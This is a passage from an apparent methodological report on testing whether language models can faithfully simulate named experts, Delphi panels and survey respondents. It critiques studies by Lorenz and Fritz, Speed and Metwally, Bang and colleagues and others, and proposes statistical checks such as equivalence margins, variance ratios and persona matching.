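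The case dates also need checking. The main text says the Court heard the cases in the first half of 2024, but the appendix describes the 2024–2025 session, up to July 2025. The appendix is probably right, because the Court heard one of the quoted cases, *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Zuch*, in April 2025. The developers give training cutoffs of October 2023 for GPT-4o, December 2023 for Llama 3.3, June 2024 for gpt-oss-120b and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Alibaba released the fifth model, Qwen3, in April 2025 without a published cutoff.

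| Model | If the cases date from October 2024 onwards | If they date from the first half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | After the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| Llama 3.3 70B | After the cutoff | After the cutoff |
| gpt-oss-120b | After the cutoff | Before the cutoff or close to it |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partly before the cutoff | Before the cutoff |
| Qwen3-32B | Unknown | Unknown |

On either reading, the top-scoring simulator could have read some of the transcripts in training. It could also search web pages that Zhang and colleagues had collected about each case, and those pages may have included reports of the hearing. Llama's score, one point lower, is better evidence of what a model can do with a case it hasn't seen.

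### Convincing answers with different content

In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024), a sample of 948 British people rated GPT-4 Turbo's imitations of public figures as more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real answers. The real answers were 520 responses that 112 people had given on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. GPT-4 Turbo answered the same questions in the role of each speaker, using the opening paragraph of that person's Wikipedia article. The judges did not know that a machine had written some of the answers. When they saw both answers side by side, the imitations' lead in authenticity was small.

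Participants rated real answers as less authentic when Herbold and colleagues attributed them to the wrong speaker, so participants had some idea of what each speaker would say.

Yet judges considered about half of the invented answers different in content from the real ones, and only about a third similar. Similarity in content was almost unrelated to authenticity (a correlation of −0.16). Different answers don't necessarily contradict each other, since they can make separate points in support of the same policy. But an analyst who knew only that an answer had passed as genuine would know almost nothing about whether the real person had said the same thing.

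Judges go by what the person could plausibly have said, and opposite answers can both be plausible. In the Dennett experiment, 11 experts chose an answer claiming that some existing robots have beliefs and desires. Dennett had written that today's smart machines "don't have beliefs". He later told Schwitzgebel and colleagues that he wished he had added a sentence, because he does think that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort. The experts may therefore have recognized something true about his wider views, but the answer they chose would still have told a reader the opposite of what he wrote.

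### Comparing positions instead of prose

Asking judges whether the answers agree, instead of who wrote them, avoids this problem. An assistant who doesn't know the source of each answer fills in a short form with the writer's recommendation, its conditions, the main reason for it and how confident the writer is. The analyst puts all the forms in the same plain style, and the expert checks the form for her own answer. Dennett could have added his sentence at this step. Judges then see two forms at a time and say whether the recommendations match, differ in detail or conflict. This is similar to coding published positions, except that the expert can correct mistakes.

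The judges should also see some pairs in which both forms come from the expert, to measure the human ceiling in the same way. As a baseline, they should see some pairs that match her form with one from a colleague in the same school of thought.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, make a formal case for ignoring style. They studied groups of three to five people who write opinions on a political question, read a draft consensus statement that a model has composed from them, and write critiques that the model uses to revise it. They argue that a stand-in for one of these people doesn't need to reproduce her words, as long as the group ends up with an equally good result. If V is the value that the participants place on the final statement and E is an average over many discussions, the basic quantity is:

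gap = | E[V with the real person] − E[V with the stand-in] |

They take the largest gap across all the decision procedures and ways of valuing the result that matter for the purpose. A small difference in substance may add a lot to the gap, because the others respond to it and the error grows, while a difference in tone adds nothing if it never affects the outcome. An analyst could borrow the idea by asking one group of legislative staff to draft advice from a file that contains the economist's real testimony, asking another group to draft it from the same file with simulated testimony instead of the real testimony, and comparing the advice.

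When the target is a school of thought, a related test is the ideological Turing test, which Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, proposed on his blog in 2011. A person passes if she can state her opponents' views so well that they can't pick her out from among themselves. An analyst can have a model pose as, for instance, an economist who favours wealth taxes, with economists who hold that view as the judges.

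Caplan's judges could ask their own questions, which makes the test much harder to pass than one with fixed answers. Schwitzgebel and colleagues assumed that Dennett experts would reliably have identified their model in a conversation, but that may no longer be a safe assumption. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes experiments with GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B in which an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time. However, those machines only had to pass as human, which is easier than passing as a public-finance economist when other economists in that field ask the questions.

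A model can also pass Caplan's test by caricaturing a school of thought. Judges might well reject the scholars who favour wealth taxes but oppose Proposition 40, while accepting a model that recites the usual arguments. The analyst therefore needs to know how often the judges reject real members of the school.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Dennett experiment with a 2026 model or run a blind comparison of a named expert's policy positions in a uniform style. The newest models in the studies above date from 2025, and those studies tested courtroom remarks and casual conversation.

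### How close is close enough

An experimenter who recruits too few judges can easily conclude that they "could not tell the difference." In the Dennett experiment, the ordinary participants' 24% did not differ significantly from the 20% expected by chance (p = 0.09). But the 95% interval ran from 19% to 29%, so they may have recognised the human answer in anywhere from none to about 11% of cases.

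To claim that two things are indistinguishable, the analyst has to decide in advance how large a difference she would be willing to ignore. This is the equivalence margin. She can then make the claim only if the whole interval around the result lies inside the margin:

chance rate − margin < every value in the 90% interval < chance rate + margin

Statisticians usually use a 90% interval here because the procedure amounts to two tests, one at each end, each with a 5% risk of error. For the ordinary participants, that interval runs from 20% to 28%, so they pass if the margin is ten points but not if it is five.

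The lower limit matters because a score far below chance also means the judges can tell the answers apart. If judges asked to find the real answer choose the simulated one 74% of the time, they have noticed a difference but are mistaken about which answer is real.

Establishing equivalence takes a lot of data. With two answers per question, and judges who can't tell them apart, the analyst needs about 860 independent judgments for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within five points, or about 215 within ten. Twenty-five experts who each judge the same ten questions provide 250 judgments, but these aren't independent, because one odd question affects all 25 experts.

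For policy work, the equivalence margin should apply to the positions experts take. In an invented example, judges compare 200 pairs of answers, each pair given by the same economist on two occasions, and find that 90% of the pairs recommend the same thing. Of 200 pairs with one real and one simulated answer, 84% do. The simulation is six points worse, with a 90% interval of about 0.5 to 11.5 points, so the analyst can't claim equivalence even with a ten-point margin. That margin would allow up to one extra wrong position in every ten, probably too many for a memo that tells a legislator how the economists will testify.

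Even a clear pass applies only to the kinds of questions and judges in the test. Hullman and colleagues classify indistinguishability tests as heuristic checks, which offer no statistical guarantee about new settings.

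## Comparing simulated panels with expert Delphi studies

A legislator may want a number that nobody can look up, such as the chance that a billionaire will leave California because of the tax. Organisations that need such estimates often run a Delphi study. Most of the answers are numbers, so an analyst can compare them directly with a simulated panel's answers.

### The rounds, and what a test needs from them

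Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed the method in the 1950s. Most versions follow these steps:

1. Every expert gets the same briefing and questions, and answers alone with an estimate and written reasons.
2. A facilitator sends round an anonymous summary of the estimates, with the main arguments for higher and lower ones.
3. Each expert revises her answer or keeps it.
4. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out, then combines the final answers, often by taking the median.

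*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. One risk assessment of five US nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years.

Few published Delphi studies report enough to serve as a test. The analyst needs each expert's own answers, because a median of 10% could come from a panel that all said 10% or one whose answers were spread between 2% and 30%. She also needs the experts' written reasons, which can show that two people understood a question differently, and the briefing material, because a simulated panel given different material is in effect answering a different question. The study must also have been published after the model's training cutoff. Lorenz and Fritz found two studies, both on cybersecurity, that had published individual estimates and reasons after the cutoffs of the main models they used.

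### Rerunning a study with simulated panellists

Lorenz and Fritz write the estimate of panellist j in round r as:

q̂ⱼ(r) = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F(r−1))

M is the language model, Q the question, E the briefing, πⱼ panellist j's persona prompt and F(r−1) the summary of the previous round (empty in round one). In the first round only the persona differs between panellists, so any disagreement must come from the personas or from randomness in the model's answers.

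To repeat a human study, the analyst keeps its briefing, question wording, question order and number of rounds. Lorenz and Fritz used five personas, including a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated panellist could see its own earlier answers, as the human experts could, and the model also wrote the facilitator's summaries. Repeating one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 55 model calls and five minutes, and cost $1.69. At that price an analyst could rerun the panel until it agreed with the experts, so her plan should also set the number of runs and the rule for combining answers.

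### Checks on quantities with known answers

The true values of most quantities in a Delphi study can't be observed, so the accuracy of the estimates can't be tested directly. Lorenz and Fritz instead set two conditions that a reliable method must meet. Its estimates must be accurate and well calibrated on similar questions whose answers are known, and they must improve when the panel gets relevant evidence and worsen when that evidence is removed. A method that meets both conditions may still be wrong. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with human experts and sensible written reasons only as supporting evidence, because experts also make mistakes.

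They took the known quantities from three public benchmarks that record how often various AI systems succeed at security tasks. They hid one success rate at a time and asked five simulated panellists, in a single round, to estimate it from the other rates and descriptions of the systems. The two frontier models were GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025.

| Benchmark | Correlation with the true rates (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Average error in points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Error from averaging the other systems |
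|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels clearly beat the simple average, and two models with downloadable weights did about as well as the frontier models. Some of the Cybench rates were public before the models' cutoffs, but when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall them without context, the errors were about three to four times as large.

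The BountyBench correlations are less impressive than they look, because success rates differ so much between the benchmark's three kinds of task. No system detected more than 12.5% of the flaws, whereas repair rates ran from 25% to 90%. Predicting the average for each kind of task, with the same prediction for every system, gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71. Lorenz and Fritz also don't report a tougher baseline, such as copying the rate of the most similar system on the list.

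Hiding the names of the systems and the benchmark, to test sensitivity to evidence, lowered the correlation to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. The values are probably negative because of the test's design. Hiding a high rate lowers the average of the remaining rates, so a panel that guesses near that average will guess too low for the best systems. Most of the improvement came from restoring the systems' names, so the models' estimates evidently made sensible use of prior information about which AI systems were stronger.

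The panellists were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

All these checks measure only accuracy, since no human expert estimated the same rates. They are relevant only to the extent that the known quantities resemble the unknown ones. An analyst who wants to simulate tax experts would need known quantities from taxation, perhaps figures published after the cutoff for the first-year revenue from recent taxes.

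### The malware study

The first human study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated appeared in March 2025 as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates*. Two panels of security experts estimated how likely an attacker was to succeed in developing malware with an AI model's help. The organisers told them to assume a 25% chance without AI, and described the model's ability by the hardest of five test tasks it could solve.

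The two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from Panel A by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, so both were closer to Panel A than Panel B was.

That comparison depends heavily on using Panel A. Since A and B were 16.6 points apart, GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from B. Panel B's estimates were generally lower than A's and Opus 4.1's were generally higher, so Opus could have been nearly 30 points from B. An analyst who had only Panel B's answers would have rated both simulations much lower. With five questions and two panels, this study can show little more than that the simulated answers, at least GPT-5.1's, were within the range of human disagreement.

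The simulated and human panels differed most on a task that the simulated panels rated at 51% to 61% and the human panels at 30% to 39%. The organisers had ordered the tasks by how long people took to solve them, and the experts had objected that the time for this one overstated its difficulty. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that this objection may explain the gap. If so, the experts used practical knowledge that the simulated panellists lacked or ignored.

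### The ransomware study

In the second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine experts estimated how AI models at five levels of ability would change ten quantities in a ransomware scenario. The study was published in December 2025, after both frontier models were released. That is better evidence that the models hadn't seen the answers than the developers' stated cutoffs, which the malware study relies on. The study isn't fully independent, though, because Fritz is an author of both papers and the simulated panel's personas were adapted from those Murray and colleagues used.

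Murray and colleagues had run a simulated panel of their own. Its probabilities were close to the experts', but it often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. Lorenz and Fritz also found close agreement on probabilities and disagreement on counts, as these estimates for the most capable AI model show:

| Quantity | Value before AI, given in the briefing | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
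|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers, first-round mean | 10 | 52 | 27 | 176 |
| Attackers, second-round median | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker, first-round mean | 200 | 524 | 312 | 970 |
| Attempts per attacker, second-round median | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Whether a simulated panel appears too cautious or too bold depends on the model and on the summary statistic used. For the number of attackers, GPT-5.1's second-round median almost matches the experts', but its first-round mean is about half theirs. A count, unlike a probability, has no upper limit, so a few experts with very high estimates can pull the mean far above the median.

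The written reasons didn't explain the gap. Both simulated panels said that law enforcement and a crowded market would limit the number of attackers, but their estimates differed by a factor of 6.5. Lorenz and Fritz used a newer model, GPT-5.5, to label 1,862 human and simulated reasons by which of 11 argument patterns they used. Once they accounted for the panel and the question, the patterns explained only another 1.8% of the variation in the estimates. Analysts therefore shouldn't assume that a simulated economist who gives the same reasons as a real one would also give a similar estimate.

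The reasons were more useful for diagnosing a badly written question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five panellists in each simulated panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. For Opus 4.1, the multiplication appeared in its reasoning record but not in the reasons it gave the panel.

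When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, GPT-5.1's median came within 6% of the experts' at every level. Opus 4.1's median was close to the experts' at the lowest level but 1.7 times theirs at the highest. The change was reasonable, but they made it after seeing that the answers disagreed. They would have been much less likely to notice a misunderstanding that happened to produce agreement. An analyst should report the original result as the test and the reworded one as a follow-up, or have someone check every question for ambiguity before either panel answers.

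### The sea-level study

To try a different field, Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues. In that study, 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. For each ice sheet, year and warming scenario, the specialists gave a middle estimate and a 5th-to-95th percentile range. Fourteen of their workbooks were usable.

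The study predates both models' training cutoffs, and Lorenz and Fritz accept that the models may have seen it. They argue, however, that its projections reach further into the future than anything a model could have memorised. This is a sound argument when testing accuracy, since nobody knows the sea level in 2300, but not when testing fidelity to the experts' answers, because their estimates for 2300 have been in print since 2019.

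However, the models don't seem to have copied the experts' answers. Lorenz and Fritz say that the simulated panels stayed close to the experts for the near future and diverged later, but the gap was already large for 2050 under high warming. Both simulated medians were about 65 millimetres, while the experts' median was 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's figure was still about half the experts', while Opus 4.1's was nearly as high as the experts' and 2.6 times GPT-5.1's.

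They then gave post-2018 measurements of the ice sheets to GPT-5.1, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. Updating a finished study this easily would be useful if the experts would have changed their estimates by a similar amount. Nobody asked the experts to update theirs, so the rerun shows only that the simulated panel responds to new evidence.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Models given expert personas answered security surveys, but their answers aligned only weakly with those of the human experts. Different models rarely gave similar answers, even with the same personas and prompts. The paper recommends such simulations for exploring ideas, but not as substitutes for individual experts. The Delphi reruns may have produced better results partly because of their detailed briefings.

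### Why first-round answers are the cleaner comparison

After the first round, each answer depends on both the expert and the summary they read between rounds. If the simulated and human panels read different summaries, the analyst can't tell whether a difference in their final answers comes from the panellists or from the summaries. In the ransomware study, the experts held a discussion guided by a facilitator, whereas the simulated panellists read a summary written by a model.

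Feedback can also spread a mistake. On the original ransom question, one Opus 4.1 panellist had started from $550,000, like the human experts, and estimated $575,000 for the weakest AI model. After the summary showed a panel average of $254,000, the panellist cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." In the GPT-5.1 panel, the one panellist who had read the question the same way noticed that the others were probably answering a different question, and kept its estimate. An analyst who saw only the final Opus answers would have thought the panel was unanimous and missed the useful warning in the first-round disagreement.

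The effect of the personas is also clearest in the first round. In the ransomware rerun, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between personas had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the security specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the estimates by only 2 to 3 points. Anyone building a simulated panel would therefore do better to use several base models than to refine the personas.

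Even first-round answers aren't fully independent if the simulated panellists remember earlier questions, because misreading question two can affect the answer to question seven. To check for this, the analyst can run the panel once with the questions in the order the experts saw them and once with a fresh conversation for every question. To test how simulated panellists revise their answers, she can give them the summary from the human study and compare their revisions with the experts'.

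### The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) recruited a new human panel, so they did not rely only on published results. They propose using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to work alongside a small group of senior experts, not to replace them. Google funded the study and employed both authors.

They first had Gemini answer questions from six published sources of expert consensus, on subjects such as concussion and back pain, and told it to use only evidence available at the time. They report that it fully matched the experts on 38 of 40 items (95%), but elsewhere in the paper they report 84% of 32 items. The appendix tables list 53 items, of which 46 (87%) count as fully aligned.

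The baseline is a bigger problem than the conflicting totals. The published experts agreed with 52 of those 53 statements, as expected, since most of the statements came from lists of recommendations the experts had already approved. Answering "agree" every time would have given the right direction on 52 items, compared with 51 for Gemini.

For the new comparison, six senior sleep specialists rated 20 statements about chronic insomnia on a five-point scale, and Gemini rated the same statements separately. Gemini's rating fell in the same band (agree, neutral or disagree) as the panel's majority on 19 of the 20, which is the study's 95% directional agreement. The exception was a statement about a newer class of sleeping drug. The specialists gave it mixed ratings and worried about the lack of long-term data, while Gemini endorsed the drugs without reservation.

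The statements came from the insomnia study that Gemini had already been tested on. The experts in that study had agreed with 19 of the 20 statements and been divided on the other, which concerned the same class of drug. If the new specialists leaned the same way on the other statements, always answering "agree" would also have scored 95% and made the same single mistake as Gemini. Copying the earlier experts' published answers would have done as well on the other statements and avoided that mistake. The new panel's answers were private, but a model with access to the earlier study could have made a very good guess at them. The paper gives the cutoff date for Gemini's evidence as February 2025 in one place and December 2023 in another, and only the December 2023 date falls before the earlier study's publication in 2024.

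An analyst can make this kind of test much harder by reversing half of the statements, so that experts should reject them, as with "Sleep hygiene alone is enough to treat chronic insomnia". A simulated panel that always agrees would then score about 50%. The analyst should also report exact matches alongside the three bands.

The specialists and Gemini gave different kinds of reasons for their ratings, which the 95% figure doesn't show. The specialists often drew on experience with patients, what was practical in a clinic, and how treatment should change over time. Gemini gave no reasons of these kinds. A doctor who relied on Gemini to learn what the panel would recommend for a particular patient would miss the part of the panel's advice that isn't in the literature.

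Speed and Metwally's later work on strength training offers somewhat better evidence that Gemini can resemble senior experts. Gemini diverged from a panel of six senior experts on only four of 159 topics, while 65% of less experienced practitioners' ratings agreed in direction with the panel's. But Gemini had helped prepare the questionnaire, and one facilitator decided what counted as a divergence. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show how much more closely Gemini matched the panel than the less experienced practitioners did.

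### Consensus among copies of a model

A simulated panel can agree internally without agreeing with experts. In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026) repeated a published study in which 24 experts had rated 180 questions about the future of AI in pathology. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 each question five times at three randomness settings. Every combination of model and setting reached consensus on more questions than the experts, who had reached it on 141.

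Pantanowitz and colleagues take this as evidence that language models can simulate a Delphi study, though they note that the models and experts did not always agree. But a faithful simulation would reach consensus about as often as the experts, and on the same questions. Five answers from one model are also not five separate opinions, and the models got no feedback between rounds. The paper mentions an earlier project in which researchers tried and failed to simulate individual Delphi participants who might miss later rounds.

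Some researchers leave out the human panel. Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, used GPT-4o mini to simulate every expert and the facilitator in 12 five-round studies of how generative AI might develop. Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12 studies, and economic inequality between countries came up in 11. Bertolotti and Mari acknowledge that these themes may have come from the opening questions, which a person wrote, or from the model's tendencies. The repetition shows that the method is fairly stable, but without a human panel for comparison, the studies can't show how closely the simulated experts match real ones.

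Bertolotti and Mari also argue that simulated panellists hardly suffer from the bandwagon effect, in which people drift towards the majority, because none has a stronger personality than the others. The Opus panellist that halved its ransom estimate to bring it closer to the others' is a clear counterexample.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tested simulated experts against actual outcomes. They gave 50 simulated experts, also built on GPT-4o mini, 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's cutoff and since resolved. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's users, although the users had more recent information.

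Good calibration alone is a modest achievement, because a forecaster can get it by always predicting the average rate. Barrett and colleagues scored the forecasts against actual events, so their test measures accuracy rather than fidelity. The same applies to DeLLMphi, which *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (2026) describes as a fully simulated panel whose members each learn from examples of a different expert forecaster.

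### Agreement without accuracy

A simulated panel can match the experts because both are right, because both make the same mistake, or because both stay close to a number in the briefing. The two human panels in the malware study disagreed so much that at least one of them must have been far from the truth. GPT-5.1's estimates were close to Panel A's, so if Panel B was nearer the truth, GPT-5.1 was wrong in much the same way as Panel A. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about measuring AI risk, makes the general point that when groups of human experts disagree, the baseline for judging simulated experts is uncertain.

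Disagreement doesn't prove that the simulation is wrong either. The simulated panellists who allowed for victims who don't pay were arguably answering the ransom question as first written, while the human experts weren't. These panellists' answers had poor fidelity, but they would have been more useful than the experts' answers in a risk model that needed the average over all attacks.

The briefing can make a simulated panel and human experts agree even if neither uses much expertise. On the ransom question, the experts' first-round median for the two weakest AI models was $550,000, the same figure given in the briefing. Copying that figure for all five levels gives an average error of about 9% relative to the experts' first-round medians, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.1's first-round medians and 19% for Opus 4.1's, both with the improved wording. Lorenz and Fritz don't report this copying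 baseline for any of the three human studies. It would do much worse on the number of attackers, where the experts' final median was three times the starting value, so the analyst should compute it separately for each question.

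## Checking whether simulated experts disagree as real ones do

A simulated panel can have the same average as the real panel and give a false picture of expert opinion. In an invented example, ten economists rate a wealth tax from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 5 ("strongly support"). Five answer 1 and five answer 5, while all ten simulated economists answer 3. Both panels have a mean and a median of 3, so the usual Delphi summaries would match perfectly. A legislator who saw only the simulated answers would expect economists to have no strong feelings about the tax, when all ten real economists feel strongly and are evenly split.

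The total variation distance between these panels is 1, the worst possible score, so this measure would reveal the error. But it doesn't show who disagrees with whom, or whether the same people disagree on the next question. To find this out, the analyst has to compare each panellist's answers across all the questions.

### Measures of disagreement

A panel's variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their mean. The simplest check is:

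variance ratio = variance of simulated answers / variance of real answers

In the example, the variances are 0 and 4, so the ratio is 0. A ratio of 1 means the simulated answers are as widely spread as the real ones. But a variance based on ten people is very imprecise. If the answers follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for one question runs from about half the estimate to more than three times it. The analyst should therefore add up each group's variances over all the questions before dividing. She should also look at the questions individually, because too much disagreement on one can cancel out too little on another.

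Two panels can have the same variance but different patterns of disagreement. On a five-point scale, the variance is 1 if five economists answer 2 and five answer 4, and also if six answer 3 and the other four answer 1, 2, 4 and 5. The first panel has two moderate camps, while the second is mostly neutral with one person at each extreme. Comparing the share of answers at the ends of the scale shows the difference. The simulated economists in the Clark Center study would fail this check because they almost never chose "strongly agree".

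The analyst should also find out whether the same questions divide both panels. The real economists might agree that billionaires should pay more and argue about how, while the simulated ones argue about whether they should pay more at all. For ratings, she can rank the questions by variance in each panel and correlate the two rankings. For answers with no natural order, she can use a measure from He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*. If pₖ is the share of n panellists who chose answer k, then:

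disagreement = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ / log₂ n

The result is 0 if everybody agrees and 1 if everybody gives a different answer. For three people, a two-to-one split gives 0.58.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) describes a simpler version, which sorts questions by whether three human annotators all agreed, split two to one or all differed. For most of the models tested, the most common mismatch with the humans was answering "uncertain" rather than giving the opposite reading. The paper suggests most of these errors are mild. But they matter more to an analyst who wants to know how a panel will split, because a panel that answers "uncertain" looks much like the ten economists who all answered 3.

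To check who disagrees with whom, she can calculate the average distance between the answers of each pair of real economists, do the same for their simulations, and correlate the two sets of distances. Ten economists make 45 pairs. A simulated panel can fail this check by dividing too neatly into camps. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found this among simulated members of the American public. Their answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers.

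The newest model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the highest figure in both ranges. It answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent, whereas the other models answered each question separately. Experts' opinions may be more tightly connected than the public's, but simulations seem to exaggerate those connections too. Bang and colleagues cite work by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers were too strongly correlated across questions. A simulated tax panel with this fault would miss the scholars who favour wealth taxes but oppose Proposition 40.

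### Matching each simulation to its target

None of these checks shows that the simulated Acemoglu resembles the real one. Swapping all of his answers with the simulated Cochrane's would not change the variance ratio, the share of extreme answers or the ranking of questions.

The matching check compares every simulation with every real expert. The invented table below gives the average distance between their answers, in steps on a five-point scale:

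| | Real A | Real B | Real C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated A | **0.5** | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Simulated B | 0.9 | **0.6** | 1.4 |
| Simulated C | 1.0 | 0.8 | **1.1** |

Each simulation's smallest distance should be in the bold cell. Simulated A and B pass, but simulated C is closer to both other economists than to its own target. An analyst who averaged the bold cells would get an error of 0.73 steps and might not notice that simulated C fails.

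Reading down the columns shows that real C's nearest simulation is simulated C, which helps to explain the failure. The persona moved the answers towards hers, but not far enough. We would expect this if C often answers 1 or 5 and the model avoids both. To test this explanation, the analyst can subtract each panel's average from its members' answers and correlate what remains between the real and simulated experts. A high correlation would mean that simulated C differs from its colleagues on the right questions and in the right direction, but by too little.

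If each simulation's nearest expert were random, one simulation on average would match its own target, however large the panel. Two matches out of three are therefore weak evidence, whereas 12 out of 20 would be strong. The questions should come from after the training cutoff, and the real experts have to disagree on them, because we can't tell experts apart by questions they all answer the same way.

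Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, use a related check for large samples in which the simulated people aren't modeled on particular real people. They measure how far each real person's full set of answers is from the nearest simulated person's, and find the distance that 95% of the real people fall within. They then divide it by the same figure calculated using the nearest other real person instead. A score of 1 means the simulated sample is as close as another real sample would be.

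Six models used demographic descriptions to simulate respondents to two surveys of Americans. They scored 1.20 to 1.28 on one survey and 1.28 to 1.37 on the other. As a baseline, Kumagae and Kaneko created imaginary people by drawing the answer to each question separately at random from the real percentages. This baseline scored 1.16 and 1.25. The comparison favors the baseline, which used real results that the models didn't have. But the baseline's scores show that a sample can match the real percentages on every question exactly and still contain few people who resemble the real ones.

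### Three sources of spread

Simulated answers can differ because the personas differ, because the same model gives different answers when asked again, or because the analyst used several base models. Only differences between personas can represent disagreement between experts. If a simulated Acemoglu supports a tax in one run and opposes it in the next, the change is noise. If Gemini and GPT give different answers for the same persona, the difference comes from the models.

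To separate the first two, the analyst runs each persona several times on the same model. B is the variance between the personas' average answers, and W is the average variance between runs of the same persona. Bang and colleagues define reliability as:

reliability = B / (B + W)

Suppose the real economists' answers to a question have a variance of 1.2 and the simulated answers do too, so the variance ratio is a perfect 1. If B, the variance between personas, is 0.3 and W, the variance between runs of the same persona, is 0.9, the reliability is 0.25, and three-quarters of the simulated disagreement is noise. Real experts' answers also contain some noise. If their reliability is 0.8, lasting differences between experts account for 0.96 of the 1.2, and the personas reproduce only 31% of that (0.3 divided by 0.96). Averaging each persona's answers over ten runs still leaves some noise, so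 the analyst should subtract a tenth of W from the variance of the averages to get B.

If she uses several base models, she should run every persona on every model and calculate B for each model separately. If she ran Acemoglu on one model and Cochrane on another, she couldn't tell whether their answers differed because of the economists or the models.

Researchers often try to increase the spread of answers by raising the model's randomness setting, telling it to avoid stereotypes or adding an invented life story. When Bang and colleagues tried such remedies on Alibaba's Qwen3.8, the excessive correlations fell, but mainly because the answers became more random. The simulated people's reliability was between 33% and 59% of real people's. Real people switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases over ten days, while simulated people switched in 15% to 18% of cases between two runs, although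 nothing had happened to change their minds. An analyst who interviewed such a panel before and after a news event would probably mistake this randomness for a shift in opinion.

### Six simulated security professionals

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* reports a survey of two managers, two analysts and two specialists who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The questions covered the centres' use of AI. Six models, including GPT-4o and two small Llama models, then simulated each of the six people ten times, which produced 60 responses per model.

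The real professionals disagreed widely. Each model only partly repeated its own answers from run to run, and the models agreed with each other even less. Their similarity to the real experts was zero in most cases, but the paper gives the scale as 0 to 1 in one place and −1 to 1 in another, so zero could mean no agreement or a middling amount. In a qualitative comparison, the researchers found that the simulated answers tended towards moderate positions and generic best practice, although the prompt had asked for diverse viewpoints.

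Many of the survey's questions asked about the respondent's own workplace, such as how far it had automated its work, which made the survey a hard test for a reason unrelated to expertise. Two managers with the same opinions could give different answers because they work in different places, and a model given only their jobs, sectors and team sizes can't infer which tools each team bought. A test of opinions should ask everyone about the same thing, as a question about Proposition 40 does. The researchers also report each model's overall similarity to the humans, which doesn't show whether each simulated professional was closest to its own target.

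They then asked the models to reproduce the percentages from a published survey of 20 practitioners. The models' answers were close to the humans' on one measure of distance but far from them on a stricter one, the chi-square divergence, because the models gave too much weight to options that few people had chosen. The chi-square divergence divides each squared error by the real share, so predicting 6% for an option that 1% chose adds 0.25 to the total, while predicting 55% for one that 50% chose adds only 0.005. With 20 people, each respondent is 5% of the sample, so the result partly reflects which rare options somebody happened to pick.

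Finally, the researchers compared seven models with annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo because its training data ended in 2021, so it couldn't have seen several of the later surveys. Agreement with the practitioners was low in every year, and no better before the models' cutoffs than after. The simulated percentages hardly changed from year to year, although the real ones did. This suggests that the models hadn't memorised the surveys. But they already did badly on surveys from before their cutoffs, so the lack of a drop afterwards doesn't count as success on the later ones. The models also gave percentages for the whole group, so this comparison can't show who disagreed with whom.

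### Simulated physicists and philosophers

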